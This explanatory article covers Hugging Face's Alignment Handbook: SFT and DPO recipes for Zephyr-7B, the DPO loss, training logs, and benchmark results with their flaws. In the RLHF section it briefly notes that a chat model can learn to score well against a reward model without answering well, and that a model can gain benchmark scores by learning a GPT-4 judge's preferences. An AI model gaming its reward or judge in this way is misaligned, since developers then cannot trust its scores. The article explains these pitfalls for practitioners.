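# Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook: open recipes for training chat models with supervised fine-tuning and DPO

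## What the handbook contains and what to know before using it

The Alignment Handbook is a public code repository from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open machine-learning models and datasets. It contains scripts and settings for turning a language model that only continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A research team at the company released it in 2023 so that anyone could rebuild the chat model Zephyr-7B from Mistral-7B, a freely available model with about seven billion parameters. The team later added settings for other models. The code is under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

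### From base model to chat model

Every chat model starts as a base model, which developers train on a huge body of text, mostly from the web, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This objective doesn't specifically teach the model to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an act on internet gambling and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a finished chat model, treated the same words as a question and answered it in two sentences. Post-training is all the training that turns a base model into a chat model.

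Turning a base model into a chat model usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model still learns to predict the next token, but now only from conversations in which an assistant answers a user well. A chat template wraps each turn in markers so that the model can tell the user's words from its own. The answers can come from human writers or from a stronger model, and training on a stronger model's answers is called distillation. When Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) skipped this stage in *ZEPHYR*, the paper on the handbook's first model, the resulting model struggled to use the chat template at all.

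A model trained only with SFT has good answers to imitate but never sees bad ones marked as bad. *Aligning LLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, a set of lecture slides by Tunstall and Beeching, illustrates this weakness with the question of whether pineapple on pizza is a crime. The base model continues the question as if it opened an announcement for a pizza party. The SFT model answers directly and in the right format, but says that it is a crime under the Geneva Convention.

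### Learning from preferences

Preference data fills that gap. Each entry has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. In the pizza example, "No" is chosen and "Yes" is rejected. Paying people to choose between answers is expensive, and Lambert says open groups could not afford data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million. A strong model can judge the answers for much less, as GPT-4 did for Zephyr's preference data.

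The older way to use such data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. After SFT, developers train a second language model, the reward model, on the comparisons until it scores chosen answers higher than rejected ones. Then the chat model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm updates the chat model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which keeps each update small. The cycle of writing, scoring and updating repeats many times.

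A reward model only approximates human judgment, so a chat model that trains against it for long enough can learn to score well without answering well. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Tunstall and Beeching complain that the procedure is unstable, has many settings and requires three large models: the one in training, the reward model and a frozen copy of the SFT model. PPO normally also needs a value function, which estimates how much reward a half-written answer will go on to earn.

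*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, May 2023) introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops both the reward model and reinforcement learning. Two models remain, the one in training and the frozen SFT copy, now called the reference model. For each pair of answers, the software computes how probable each answer is under both models. It then adjusts the model in training to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one than it is under the reference model. The model learns only from existing pairs and writes no answers during training, so a run looks much like SFT. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the method as close to supervised learning.

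Rafailov and colleagues reported that DPO matched or beat RLHF with PPO "with virtually no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings a developer picks before training. They left open how well a DPO model handles prompts unlike its training data, compared with a model that learned from an explicit reward. Later experience cast doubt on the claim about tuning. By Lambert's account, no model with much influence used DPO until the fall of 2023, and the breakthrough models, including Zephyr, all depended on someone finding a lower learning rate (the size of each adjustment). Because one poorly chosen setting can keep developers from seeing for months that a method works, a public file of working settings is very useful.

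### The gap in 2023, and who set out to fill it

The README of *The Alignment Handbook* (2023) makes the team's case for the project. It describes the many open chat models and datasets that followed ChatGPT and Meta's Llama, most of them focused on supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The InstructGPT and Llama 2 papers had reported significant gains from also training on preferences, but few public resources explained how to do this, what data to collect or what to measure.

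Lambert recalls that people openly doubted RLHF in the same period, when "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a common phrase. He co-wrote the handbook and so is hardly neutral, but the comparison in the Zephyr paper supports his account. Of the ten open rivals that Tunstall and colleagues included, seven had only SFT, and three also had preference training: Llama 2 Chat and two sizes of Xwin-LM. So the gap was real, though a few groups had already trained on preferences, and Xwin-LM's developers had used AI-generated preferences and PPO.

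Hugging Face's H4 team, short for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", built the repository. Its original citation credits Lewis Tunstall, Edward Beeching, Nathan Lambert, Nazneen Rajani, Alexander Rush and Thomas Wolf; the current one adds Shengyi Huang, Kashif Rasul, Alvaro Bartolome and Carlos Patiño. The repository was created on 25 August 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. The Zephyr paper directed readers there for the code in October 2023, before the team released the full training code on 10 November. The team released No Robots, a set of 10,000 instructions and answers that human annotators wrote from scratch, at the same time.

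### What "alignment" means here

In AI safety, "alignment" usually concerns whether a system's aims fit what people want, including when the system is capable of serious harm. The H4 team uses the word more narrowly to mean intent alignment, in which the model does what the user was asking for. Ouyang and colleagues had framed their goal the same way, as acting in accordance with the user's intention. Tunstall and colleagues call a model unaligned if it does "not respond well to natural prompts". A model that writes a persuasive phishing email on request would count as aligned under that definition.

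*Zephyr: Direct Distillation of LM Alignment* openly states that the work focused on helpfulness and did not consider whether the model produces harmful text or gives illegal advice, partly because safety data is harder to build by distillation from publicly available models. This is easy to miss because the team's name includes "Harmless" and the README mentions gains in "helpfulness and safety" from preference training in general. Anyone who wants to publicly release a model trained with the main recipe still needs to do the safety work.

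### Inside the repository

The handbook is small. Excluding tests, *huggingface / alignment-handbook* (2025), an automated analysis of the source code from June of that year, counts 11 Python files, totaling about 1,300 lines, and 26 settings files. Two folders matter to most users.

The `scripts` folder holds the programs that do the training. The README lists four kinds:

- continued pretraining, which feeds a base model more plain text, for instance to teach it another language;
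- SFT;
- DPO;
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which merges SFT and preference training into a single stage.

Each recipe in the `recipes` folder consists of a YAML file (a plain-text format of names and values) and the commands to start one training run. The file sets every parameter of the run, including the starting model, the datasets and the share of each to use, and the learning rate. The user runs a script and passes it the recipe. The November 2024 library code also accepts changes on the command line, so a user can try a different learning rate without editing the file. One recipe, `gpt2-nl`, demonstrates the whole chain by taking GPT-2, a small, old model, through continued pretraining in Dutch, then SFT and DPO.

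Each script can train in two ways, and the choice depends mostly on hardware. Full training updates every parameter, which takes far more memory than running the model because the software must also store a gradient and some running statistics for each parameter. Training a seven-billion-parameter model this way can easily need more memory than a single graphics processor (GPU) has. DeepSpeed ZeRO-3, a method from Microsoft, splits the parameters, gradients and statistics across several GPUs. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *Training using multiple GPUs*, a poster recommends the handbook's ZeRO-3 settings as the example to follow.

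QLoRA needs less memory than full fine-tuning. It freezes the model, compresses its parameters to four bits each, and trains only pairs of small matrices added on top. With the handbook's default size of 16 for these matrices, a 4,096 by 4,096 block of parameters, which occurs in Mistral-7B, requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The scripts also support plain LoRA, which skips the compression. Tunstall and colleagues had not tried such methods for the paper but expected similar results. In January 2024 the team published both full and QLoRA versions of the Zephyr models on Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* page, so users can compare the two.

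The handbook needs only eleven files because TRL, Hugging Face's collection of post-training methods, contains the code that computes the SFT and DPO losses and updates the model. The handbook's own code reads the recipe, mixes the datasets, applies the chat template and calls TRL; its settings for SFT and DPO are TRL's with a few defaults changed. The handbook therefore depends on software that keeps changing. Hugging Face's *TRL* page now announces a version 1 that "marks a real shift in what TRL is". The required version of PyTorch, the underlying machine-learning library, has also changed, from 2.1.2 in the README of May 2025 to 2.6.0 in the later one, and both READMEs warn that the exact version matters for reproducibility. Someone who follows the current instructions will not be running the same software as in November 2023.

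Some of the announced contents were never added. The README still lists reward modelling and rejection sampling under "Contents", but neither is among the four kinds of script. In rejection sampling, a model writes many answers, a reward model picks the best, and the model then trains on those. The November 2024 code contains a function that formats preference data for a reward model but no settings for training one, so the team seems to have dropped a plan to support it. DPO had made a reward model unnecessary for everything they went on to release. A user who needs one can use the reward-model trainer that Hugging Face ships in TRL.

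The team also dropped the teaching material. They had written that they were working on guides to DPO and to gathering human preferences, and the README of May 2025 still showed a `chapters` folder for educational content. The code analysis a month later found one file in the format of Hugging Face's online courses, and it was two lines long. The later README no longer lists the folder. Despite its name, the handbook explains little, so newcomers will need to learn the methods elsewhere.

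### Releases and present state

The README records these releases:

- **10 November 2023:** training code for Zephyr-7B-β, and the No Robots dataset
- **18 January 2024:** a comparison of DPO with two rival methods, KTO and IPO
- **1 February 2024:** a recipe for Constitutional AI, in which a model revises its own answers against written principles
- **1 March 2024:** Zephyr 7B Gemma, built on Google's Gemma 7B
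- **12 March 2024:** StarChat2 15B, a coding assistant
- **12 April 2024:** Zephyr 141B, trained with ORPO from Mixtral 8x22B, with Argilla and KAIST AI
- **18 August 2024:** SmolLM-Instruct v0.2, from Hugging Face's own family of small models
- **21 November 2024:** SmolLM2-Instruct
- **24 July 2025:** the full post-training recipe for SmolLM3-3B, which can reason at length before it answers or reply directly

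Six of the nine fall in the first five months, and there has been little activity since the last one. In July 2026, *Is huggingface/alignment-handbook still actively maintained?* (2026), a page on Beam, a site that tracks AI software, dated the latest commit (a recorded change to the code) to 8 April 2026. It listed 34 contributors and 5,625 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), 18 of them from the previous month. The page called the project "stalling", but Beam's *huggingface/alignment-handbook* profile from May 2026 had called it "dying" on much the same numbers, so the labels deserve less weight than the dates.

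The handbook's version number is 0.4.0.dev0, where "dev" marks it as unfinished. Ecosyste.ms lists no formal releases on GitHub. An early version, 0.2.0, is available as a ready-made Python package, but the later recipes are in the repository, and the README's installation instructions use the repository too. Without a release number to cite, anyone who wants others to be able to repeat a run should record the exact commit and the versions of TRL and PyTorch.

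## Training Zephyr-7B: supervised fine-tuning, then DPO

Rebuilding Zephyr-7B takes two training runs, first SFT on Mistral-7B and then DPO on the resulting model. *Instructions to Replicate Zephyr-7b-β*, the handbook's page for this recipe, gives one command for each run. Each command starts Hugging Face's Accelerate launcher with a file of hardware settings and specifies the script (`run_sft.py` or `run_dpo.py`) and the recipe. The team has published its SFT models, so someone who only wants to try DPO can skip the first run.

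### The conversations

The SFT data comes from UltraChat, 1.47 million dialogues that GPT-3.5-turbo wrote on 30 topics and 20 types of text material. Tunstall and colleagues describe the general method for building such sets without writing the conversations by hand, in which a strong model answers a starting prompt, writes a new instruction based on that answer, and repeats the process.

The team first trained on the whole dataset, and the resulting model had two faults. It capitalized words incorrectly, and it opened answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. The team traced both faults to the data. They corrected the capitalization errors, which affected about 5% of the dataset, with rules that assign each word its likely case, and they filtered out the evasive replies. About 200,000 dialogues remained, roughly one in seven.

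According to Hugging Face's official model card, *zephyr-7b-beta*, removing the "in-built alignment" of the training datasets made the model more helpful, but also likely to write problematic text when a user asks for it.

### The SFT run

The learning rate for SFT rises to a peak of 2e-5 over the first 10% of the steps, then follows a cosine curve down toward zero, so the model changes a lot early on and settles at the end. One pass through the data (one epoch) is enough.

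Dialogues vary in length, and padding the short ones wastes GPU computation. The recipe therefore uses packing, which Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes as putting several short examples into the same input sequence. Each packed sequence for Zephyr holds 2,048 tokens.

Batch size, the number of sequences used for each update, is the one SFT setting that clearly changed after the paper. The original run used 512. According to Hugging Face's *Model Card for Mistral 7B SFT β*, it reached that number by having 16 GPUs each process 8 sequences at a time and adding up the results of four such rounds before each update. Featherless' *zephyr 7b sft full* (2023), a page from a model-hosting company, lists a batch size of 128 for the later handbook checkpoint, with the same learning rate and schedule. The smaller batch gives four times as many updates from the same data.

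The change made little difference to loss on held-out dialogues, the usual measure. The original SFT model had a loss of 0.9399, and Hugging Face's *zephyr 7b sft full* reports 0.9353 for the later checkpoint. Another user's rerun on eight GPUs reached 0.9366, according to Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-sft-full*, so this stage seems easy to reproduce.

### The scheduler bug

According to the handbook's instructions, TRL's SFTTrainer, which runs SFT, had a bug in its learning-rate scheduler that ended training early. The instructions include no explanation of the bug, but the training logs contain clues to what happened.

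The original SFT run probably completed its one planned epoch, although the last entry on its model card is step 272, at 0.67 of an epoch. At that rate, a full epoch would have taken about 406 steps of 512 examples, or 208,000 examples, which is about the number of dialogues before packing. Packing combined these dialogues into fewer sequences. The later run finished its epoch in 1,090 steps of 128 sequences, or 139,520 in total, and the original run's 272 steps of 512 come to almost the same number, 139,264.

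So the original run had probably used all its data with 134 steps left in the learning-rate schedule. On a standard cosine curve, the learning rate would have been at about 30% of its peak when the data ran out, instead of close to zero, so the model would have missed most of the small final updates that help it converge.

TRL's developers later changed SFTTrainer to pack the whole dataset before training starts, as described in the release notes *IPO & KTO & cDPO loss, DPOTrainer*. This probably fixed the scheduler's step count, since the number of steps can be calculated correctly once the data is packed. It also meant that new runs started DPO from a slightly different SFT model than the one in the paper.

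### The preference pairs

The DPO data comes from UltraFeedback, which has about 64,000 prompts. Four language models from families such as Claude, Falcon and Llama answered each prompt. GPT-4 then rated every answer on criteria including honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed the instruction.

DPO needs pairs, so the team had to reduce four answers to two. They took the answer with the highest mean score as the chosen one and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one. Tunstall and colleagues preferred this to always rejecting the worst answer because it gives more diverse pairs and makes the task more challenging. A third of the time, the rejected answer is the second best, and the model has to learn from a smaller difference.

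The reasoning is plausible, but the paper has no experiment comparing the two choices, and later work gives some reason for doubt. In *Lecture 6*, part of a course on post-training, Lambert cites 2025 research arguing that the gap between the chosen and rejected answers matters more than which models wrote them. If so, the random pick may lose useful signal because it narrows the average gap.

### The DPO loss

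DPO shares RLHF's goal of a high reward without much drift from the reference model. For any given reward, mathematicians can write down the best model under that goal. It takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(reward/β), and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Solving this formula for the reward gives:

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

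The symbols mean the following:

- x is the prompt and y is an answer to it.
- π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer.
- π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the reference model gives to the same answer.
- β sets how strongly the reference model holds the trained model back.
- Z(x) is the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt.
- log is the natural logarithm.

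The Zephyr paper misprints this formula, giving the ratio π/π_ref instead of its logarithm. The paper's own loss includes the logarithm, and so does the reward formula in *Spread Preference Annotation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024), whose method starts from a Zephyr-style SFT model.

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, since the possible answers are endless. DPO avoids the problem by comparing two answers to the same prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Z(x) is the same for both, so it cancels. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the chance that the chosen answer wins:

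loss = −log σ( β log [π(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log [π(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here y_c is the chosen answer, y_r is the rejected one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid function, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. The quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin. The loss is close to zero when the margin is large and positive, and roughly equals the margin's absolute value when the margin is strongly negative.

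For each update, the software therefore gets both answers' probabilities from the reference model and the model being trained, then puts the four numbers into the loss to adjust the model being trained. The reference model never changes, so the software can also compute its probabilities for the whole dataset in advance. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory by about half.

The third step gives each pair a weight between 0 and 1, equal to σ(rejected answer's reward − chosen answer's reward). Every pair's weight starts at 0.5. It shrinks toward 0 once the model ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, and grows toward 1 if the model strongly favors the rejected answer.

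### Old and new DPO settings

The handbook no longer recommends the paper's settings. Its revised recipe trains for one epoch at β = 0.01 instead of three epochs at β = 0.1, and the team found the resulting model comparable to the original. They searched for new settings because of the scheduler bug and because Argilla, a data-tools company, had found a few thousand wrong labels in UltraFeedback. They haven't said how much each contributed. The revised model dates from 10 January 2024, two months after the handbook's release, according to the commit history of Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full*.

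The table compares the original run with the team's QLoRA run of the revised recipe, whose log is in Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*.

| Setting | Original run | Revised QLoRA run |
|---|---|---|
| β | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Epochs | 3 | 1 |
| Peak learning rate | 5e-7 | 5e-6 |
| Schedule after 10% warm-up | linear | cosine |
| Batch size (pairs) | 32 | 64 |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 |
| What the run trains | all parameters | small added matrices |

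Tunstall and colleagues used A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory each, and their experiments typically took two to four hours. The revised recipe needs eight 80 GB GPUs for full training. The QLoRA commands in the instructions start a single process, so they use one GPU. The logged QLoRA run used 8 GPUs, with 4 pairs on each and 2 gradient accumulation steps per update, for a batch of 64 pairs. The same settings on one GPU give a batch of only 8, so keeping the batch at 64 requires 16 accumulation steps.

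To reach a margin of 1, the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one must be 10 higher than under the reference model when β = 0.1, and 100 higher when β = 0.01. With the lower β, pairs therefore keep a substantial weight for longer, and the model moves further in a single pass. Lambert warns that a model with too small a β can over-optimize.

People still confuse the two values. In *Question*, a Hugging Face discussion about a small Gemma model, eengad thought the handbook's default was 0.1. The model's creator replied that it was 0.01 and linked to the Zephyr recipe file.

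### Reading a real training log

The QLoRA log shows how the loss behaves in practice. Every 100 steps, the software tested the model on held-out pairs and recorded the averages. The "reward" in the log is β log (π/π_ref), without the Z term. The table's step 0 values are derived from the later entries.

| Step | Loss | Reward, chosen | Reward, rejected | Margin | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected |
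|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −250.2 | −251.8 |
| 100 | 0.679 | 0.045 | 0.012 | 0.033 | −245.6 | −250.6 |
| 500 | 0.568 | −0.722 | −1.241 | 0.519 | −322.3 | −375.8 |
| End | 0.547 | −0.861 | −1.525 | 0.664 | −336.2 | −404.3 |

At the start of DPO, the model in training and the reference model are identical, so every ratio is 1, every margin is 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = ln 2, or about 0.693. A DPO run that starts far from this value probably has the wrong reference model.

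The card doesn't list β, but it can be calculated from the log. Between step 100 and the end, the reward of the chosen answers fell by 0.906 and their log-probability fell by 90.6, so β is 0.01. The settings that a forum user copied from the recipe in *Fine-tune a SFT model with direct preference optimization (DPO) Notebook* include the same β and a limit of 1,024 tokens per example.

Dividing a reward by β gives the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of DPO. The chosen answers' final reward of −0.861 means their log-probability fell by about 86, while that of the rejected answers fell by about 153. DPO thus made even the chosen answers less likely. The fall of 86 is for a whole answer, so over 300 tokens it makes each token about a quarter less probable on average.

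The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it doesn't reward the model for keeping the chosen answer likely in absolute terms. Here the difference grew by about 66, which gives the margin of 0.664 when multiplied by β. The margin would be the same if the chosen answers' log-probabilities had stayed constant and those of the rejected answers had fallen by 66. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair, and the loss doesn't directly constrain how good those are.

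Lambert calls this a subtle risk of DPO and points to the same drift in a run of Olmo 1B, a small open model. It also happens without QLoRA. Hugging Face's *zephyr-7b-dpo-full* describes a separate run that ended with mean rewards of −0.652 and −1.472. The drift doesn't necessarily ruin a model. In the original Zephyr run, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell by 45 and that of the rejected ones by 83, and that run produced the model that made the recipe famous. But the drift makes a growing margin weak evidence of better answers, so someone has to read what the model writes.

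### Why the loss is higher than the margin suggests

The final loss of 0.547 in the log also looks too high, because putting the final mean margin of 0.664 into the formula gives 0.415. Both figures are correct. They differ because the software calculates the loss for each pair before averaging, and pairs that the model gets wrong add more to the loss than equally lopsided correct pairs take away.

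Suppose there are only two pairs, with margins of 1.664 and −0.336. Their mean margin is also 0.664, but their losses are 0.173 and 0.875, which average 0.524. The real run had many pairs like the second one, since the final model still ranked 26% of the held-out pairs incorrectly. It had already ranked 70% correctly at step 100, when the mean margin was tiny. The rest of the training mostly widened the margins and only slightly increased the share of pairs ranked correctly.

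The original run is a more extreme case. Its model card lists a final mean margin of 3.796, for which the formula gives a loss of 0.022, but the actual loss on held-out pairs was 0.750. That is worse than the 0.693 of a model that has learned nothing, even though the trained model ranked 78% of the pairs correctly. The loss was high because the model got some pairs wrong by a wide margin. A pair with a margin of −3 has a loss of 3.05, so if the other 22% were like that, they alone would add 0.67 to the average.

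In the training log, the loss stayed around 0.5 for the first epoch, then dropped to about 0.09 as soon as the second began and to about 0.02 at the start of the third, because the model was seeing the same pairs again and had memorized them. Held-out loss rose slowly from a low of 0.496 at step 400. Tunstall and colleagues trained past the first epoch, where most practitioners would have stopped, and were surprised to find that the overfitted model did better on chat benchmarks. Held-out DPO loss is therefore a poor guide to when to stop training with this recipe.

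### Two ways the run goes wrong

The first mistake is to skip SFT. Tunstall and colleagues ran DPO directly on Mistral-7B for one epoch, then gave the model a riddle about a runner who overtakes the second person in a race. The model answered correctly but then kept printing the markers that open the system's, user's and assistant's turns, with no text between them. A model that had gone through SFT before DPO gave the same answer, word for word, and then stopped.

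This is probably because DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two answers in a pair. Both answers use the same chat template, so the template contributes little to that difference. SFT trains the model on the formatted conversations themselves. If a finished model fills its answers with stray turn markers, the first thing to check is whether the DPO recipe mistakenly started from the base model instead of the SFT model.

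The second mistake is too much SFT, which is harder to spot. The best model in the paper had one epoch of SFT and three of DPO. When the team trained the SFT model for more than one epoch, longer DPO training lowered the final model's scores. They don't explain why. Loss curves are unlikely to reveal the problem, because even the successful run overfitted badly. Comparing the answers or chat scores of models saved after each epoch of DPO can reveal it.

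## Checking the trained model: scores, faulty data and safety

Held-out loss is a poor measure of a DPO model's quality, so the H4 team judged Zephyr mainly by two chat benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. GPT-4 grades the answers in both.

### How the two tests work

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced MT-Bench in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* because existing benchmarks showed little difference between a chat model and its base model, although users strongly preferred the chat model. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and ten in each of eight categories such as writing, reasoning, mathematics and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 gives each of the 160 answers a mark from 1 to 10, and the model's score is the mean.

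AlpacaEval has 805 questions without follow-ups. For each one, GPT-4 compares the model's answer with one from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and picks the better answer. The score is the percentage of comparisons the model wins. For a win rate p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/805), or about 1.03 points at 90.6%, so a gap of one point between two models could easily be due to chance.

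People use GPT-4 as a judge because its choices mostly match human ones. Zheng and colleagues compared its choices with about 3,000 expert votes and found that they agreed over 80% of the time, about as often as two humans agree with each other.

### Zephyr's scores in 2023

Tunstall and colleagues published these results, with a dash where they had no score:

| Model | Parameters | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
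|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct v0.1 | 7B | 6.84 | – |
| Zephyr-7B-β | 7B | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Llama2-Chat | 70B | 6.86 | 92.66 |
| WizardLM v1.0 | 70B | 7.71 | – |
| Xwin-LM v0.1 | 70B | – | 95.57 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | unknown | 7.94 | 89.37 |
| GPT-4 | unknown | 8.99 | 95.28 |

Zephyr beat Llama2-Chat-70B on MT-Bench with a tenth of the parameters, a result the paper's abstract highlights. On AlpacaEval, Zephyr scored slightly lower than Llama2-Chat-70B, but the difference could be due to chance.

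The paper's breakdown by category shows Zephyr far behind the proprietary models in mathematics and coding, a weakness that isn't visible in the averages. Hugging Face's model card lists a score of 12.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which introduces a rival family of open models called Tülu 2, reports 28% for Zephyr using a different prompting method. Llama2-Chat-70B, the larger model that Zephyr had beaten on MT-Bench, got 59% in the same test.

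Ivison and colleagues also reran AlpacaEval, using one version of GPT-4 to judge all models because the test didn't specify a version. Zephyr had nearly tied with Llama2-Chat-70B in the published results, but in the rerun its win rate fell from 90.60% to 86.3%, while the 70B model's rose to 94.5%. Even the 7B version of Llama2-Chat did slightly better than Zephyr, at 87.3%. Running both models with the same judge is therefore a better way to compare a new model with Zephyr than copying Zephyr's published score.

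### Whether DPO made the difference

To find out which stage of training mattered, Tunstall and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in four ways. The figures after ± are standard errors.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.76 ± 1.63 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.65 ± 1.23 |
| SFT, then more SFT on UltraFeedback's best answers | 6.19 | 78.54 ± 1.44 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 ± 1.22 |

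Adding DPO to SFT raised the MT-Bench score by 0.36 points and the AlpacaEval score by 0.42 points. The paper describes this as "a large increase in both benchmarks", but that isn't true of AlpacaEval, where the gain is about a third of the standard error.

The final model is better evidence for DPO. After three epochs, it scored 0.70 higher on MT-Bench and almost five points higher on AlpacaEval than the model trained with SFT alone. The AlpacaEval gain is about three times the standard error of the difference. Both scores fell when the SFT model was instead trained further to imitate UltraFeedback's best answers, though the paper says this extra SFT made no impact. So DPO's gain probably comes from contrasting good answers with rejected ones, not just from seeing more good ones.

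How long to train is much less certain. The team chose the highest-scoring model, but most of the combinations of SFT and DPO epochs they tried scored between about 7.0 and 7.3 on MT-Bench. In *RLHF progress*, an Interconnects newsletter post from the month after the paper, Lambert wrote that people often consider differences of this size noise, and that it isn't clear that longer training changed the model.

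The paper has no standard errors for MT-Bench, but a rough calculation supports Lambert. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the mean of 160 scores would have a standard error of about 0.2. Three epochs could therefore easily have scored better than two by chance.

### GPT-4 as teacher and judge

GPT-4 rated Zephyr's preference data and also graded the tests. A model can therefore score higher by learning GPT-4's preferences, whether or not users share them. Lambert suggested on Interconnects that this might count as "a hard-to-measure form of eval contamination". Tunstall and colleagues name the use of GPT-4 as their study's main limitation, because it is known to favor both models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong.

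The preference for longer answers is the easiest of these to test. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each one with a reworded copy of the list, which added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 in only two. So GPT-4 rarely favors crude padding, though it may still have a milder preference for long answers.

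In the AlpacaEval rerun by Ivison and colleagues, Zephyr's answers were nearly twice as long as those of Tülu 2+DPO 7B, a model trained with Zephyr's DPO settings. The Tülu model won almost as often (85.1%). But human voters also tend to pick longer answers. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which includes a new analysis of the MT-Bench votes, reports a strong correlation between length and winning for both GPT-4 and the human experts. Part of this correlation probably reflects real quality, since a fuller answer is often more useful.

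The evidence that GPT-4 favors its own writing is weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, but Zheng and colleagues had too little data to call this a bias. *InspectorRAGet* describes the same tendency, but it draws on the same votes and so doesn't independently confirm the finding.

GPT-4 could also be wrong about whether a mathematics answer was correct. In 20 trials with ten mathematics questions, it accepted an incorrect answer 14 times, but only three times when the prompt included a reference solution. It is therefore better to give the judge reference solutions for the mathematics questions when running MT-Bench.

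A newer judge doesn't remove these problems. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the bias toward long answers differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's models may fail for another's. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that padding biased judges that handle both images and text even more than answer order did, and that these judges tended to give their own answers higher marks. Sensible precautions are to use a judge from a different family than the model that rated the training data, and to report average answer length next to the score.

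### Test questions in the training data

Zephyr scored 57.44% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. This was higher than the other four 7B models in the paper and all but one of the larger ones, but the result is flawed because Zephyr had trained on some of the test's questions, paired with the answers GPT-4 preferred. Ivison and colleagues later found these questions in UltraFeedback, part of Zephyr's training data, and left TruthfulQA out of their comparisons with any model trained on that dataset.

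Nobody has shown how much having TruthfulQA questions in the training data helped Zephyr. Notus, another model trained on the same prompts, scored three points lower on the test. Still, we can learn little from the TruthfulQA score of any model trained on the original UltraFeedback. Developers who want to use the test need to remove its questions from the training data first.

### Bad answers with top marks

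UltraFeedback also had wrong labels. GPT-4 had rated each answer separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, on a scale that Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page gives as 1 to 5, and had written a critique with one overall score. When staff at Argilla sorted the chosen answers by score, they found some with an overall score of 10 but a highly negative critique, so DPO had been training Zephyr to prefer some very bad answers. They reported the bug, told the H4 team, and narrowed the problem down to about 2,000 examples, according to Argilla's *notus-7b-v1* model card.

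Argilla then trained Notus with Zephyr's recipe, but chose the best answer by the mean of the four ratings instead of the overall score. This changed the chosen answer for about half of the prompts. The results were almost the same as Zephyr's:

| Model | Chosen answer | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (% wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-β | highest overall score | 7.34 | 90.60 |
| Notus-7B-v1 | highest mean rating | 7.30 | 91.42 |

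Argilla announced that Notus surpassed Zephyr on AlpacaEval, but the gain of 0.82 points is smaller than Zephyr's standard error of 1.03. The new ranking also changed about 50% of the choices, although the bug affected only about 3% of the examples, so most of the changes were between answers that GPT-4 had scored correctly in both ways. The experiment shows that Zephyr's scores didn't depend much on which of the two rankings the team used, but it can't show how much harm the bug did. Argilla left open which ranking would work better once the bug was fixed.

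The table follows Argilla's account of how Zephyr's data was made, which contradicts the Zephyr paper. Tunstall and colleagues write that they chose the answer with the highest mean score, whereas Argilla says they used the overall score from the critique. Argilla is very probably right. Its staff found the mismatched overall scores in Zephyr's published training set, and ranking the answers by mean rating changed half of the choices, which would not have happened if the H4 team had already ranked them that way.

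Other ways of picking pairs may matter more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) compares several on UltraFeedback's prompts by mean gain over four tests. The original pairs gave 0.037. UltraFeedback's way of choosing pairs, applied to newly generated answers, gave 0.036, and random pairs gave 0.046. MaxMin, which judging by its name pairs the best answer with the worst, gave 0.111, and DeltaQwen gave 0.137. This is some evidence against the H4 team's decision to pick the rejected answer at random. But nearly all of MaxMin's gain and four-fifths of DeltaQwen's came from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2, a later version of AlpacaEval, so the doubts about leaked questions and model judges apply here too.

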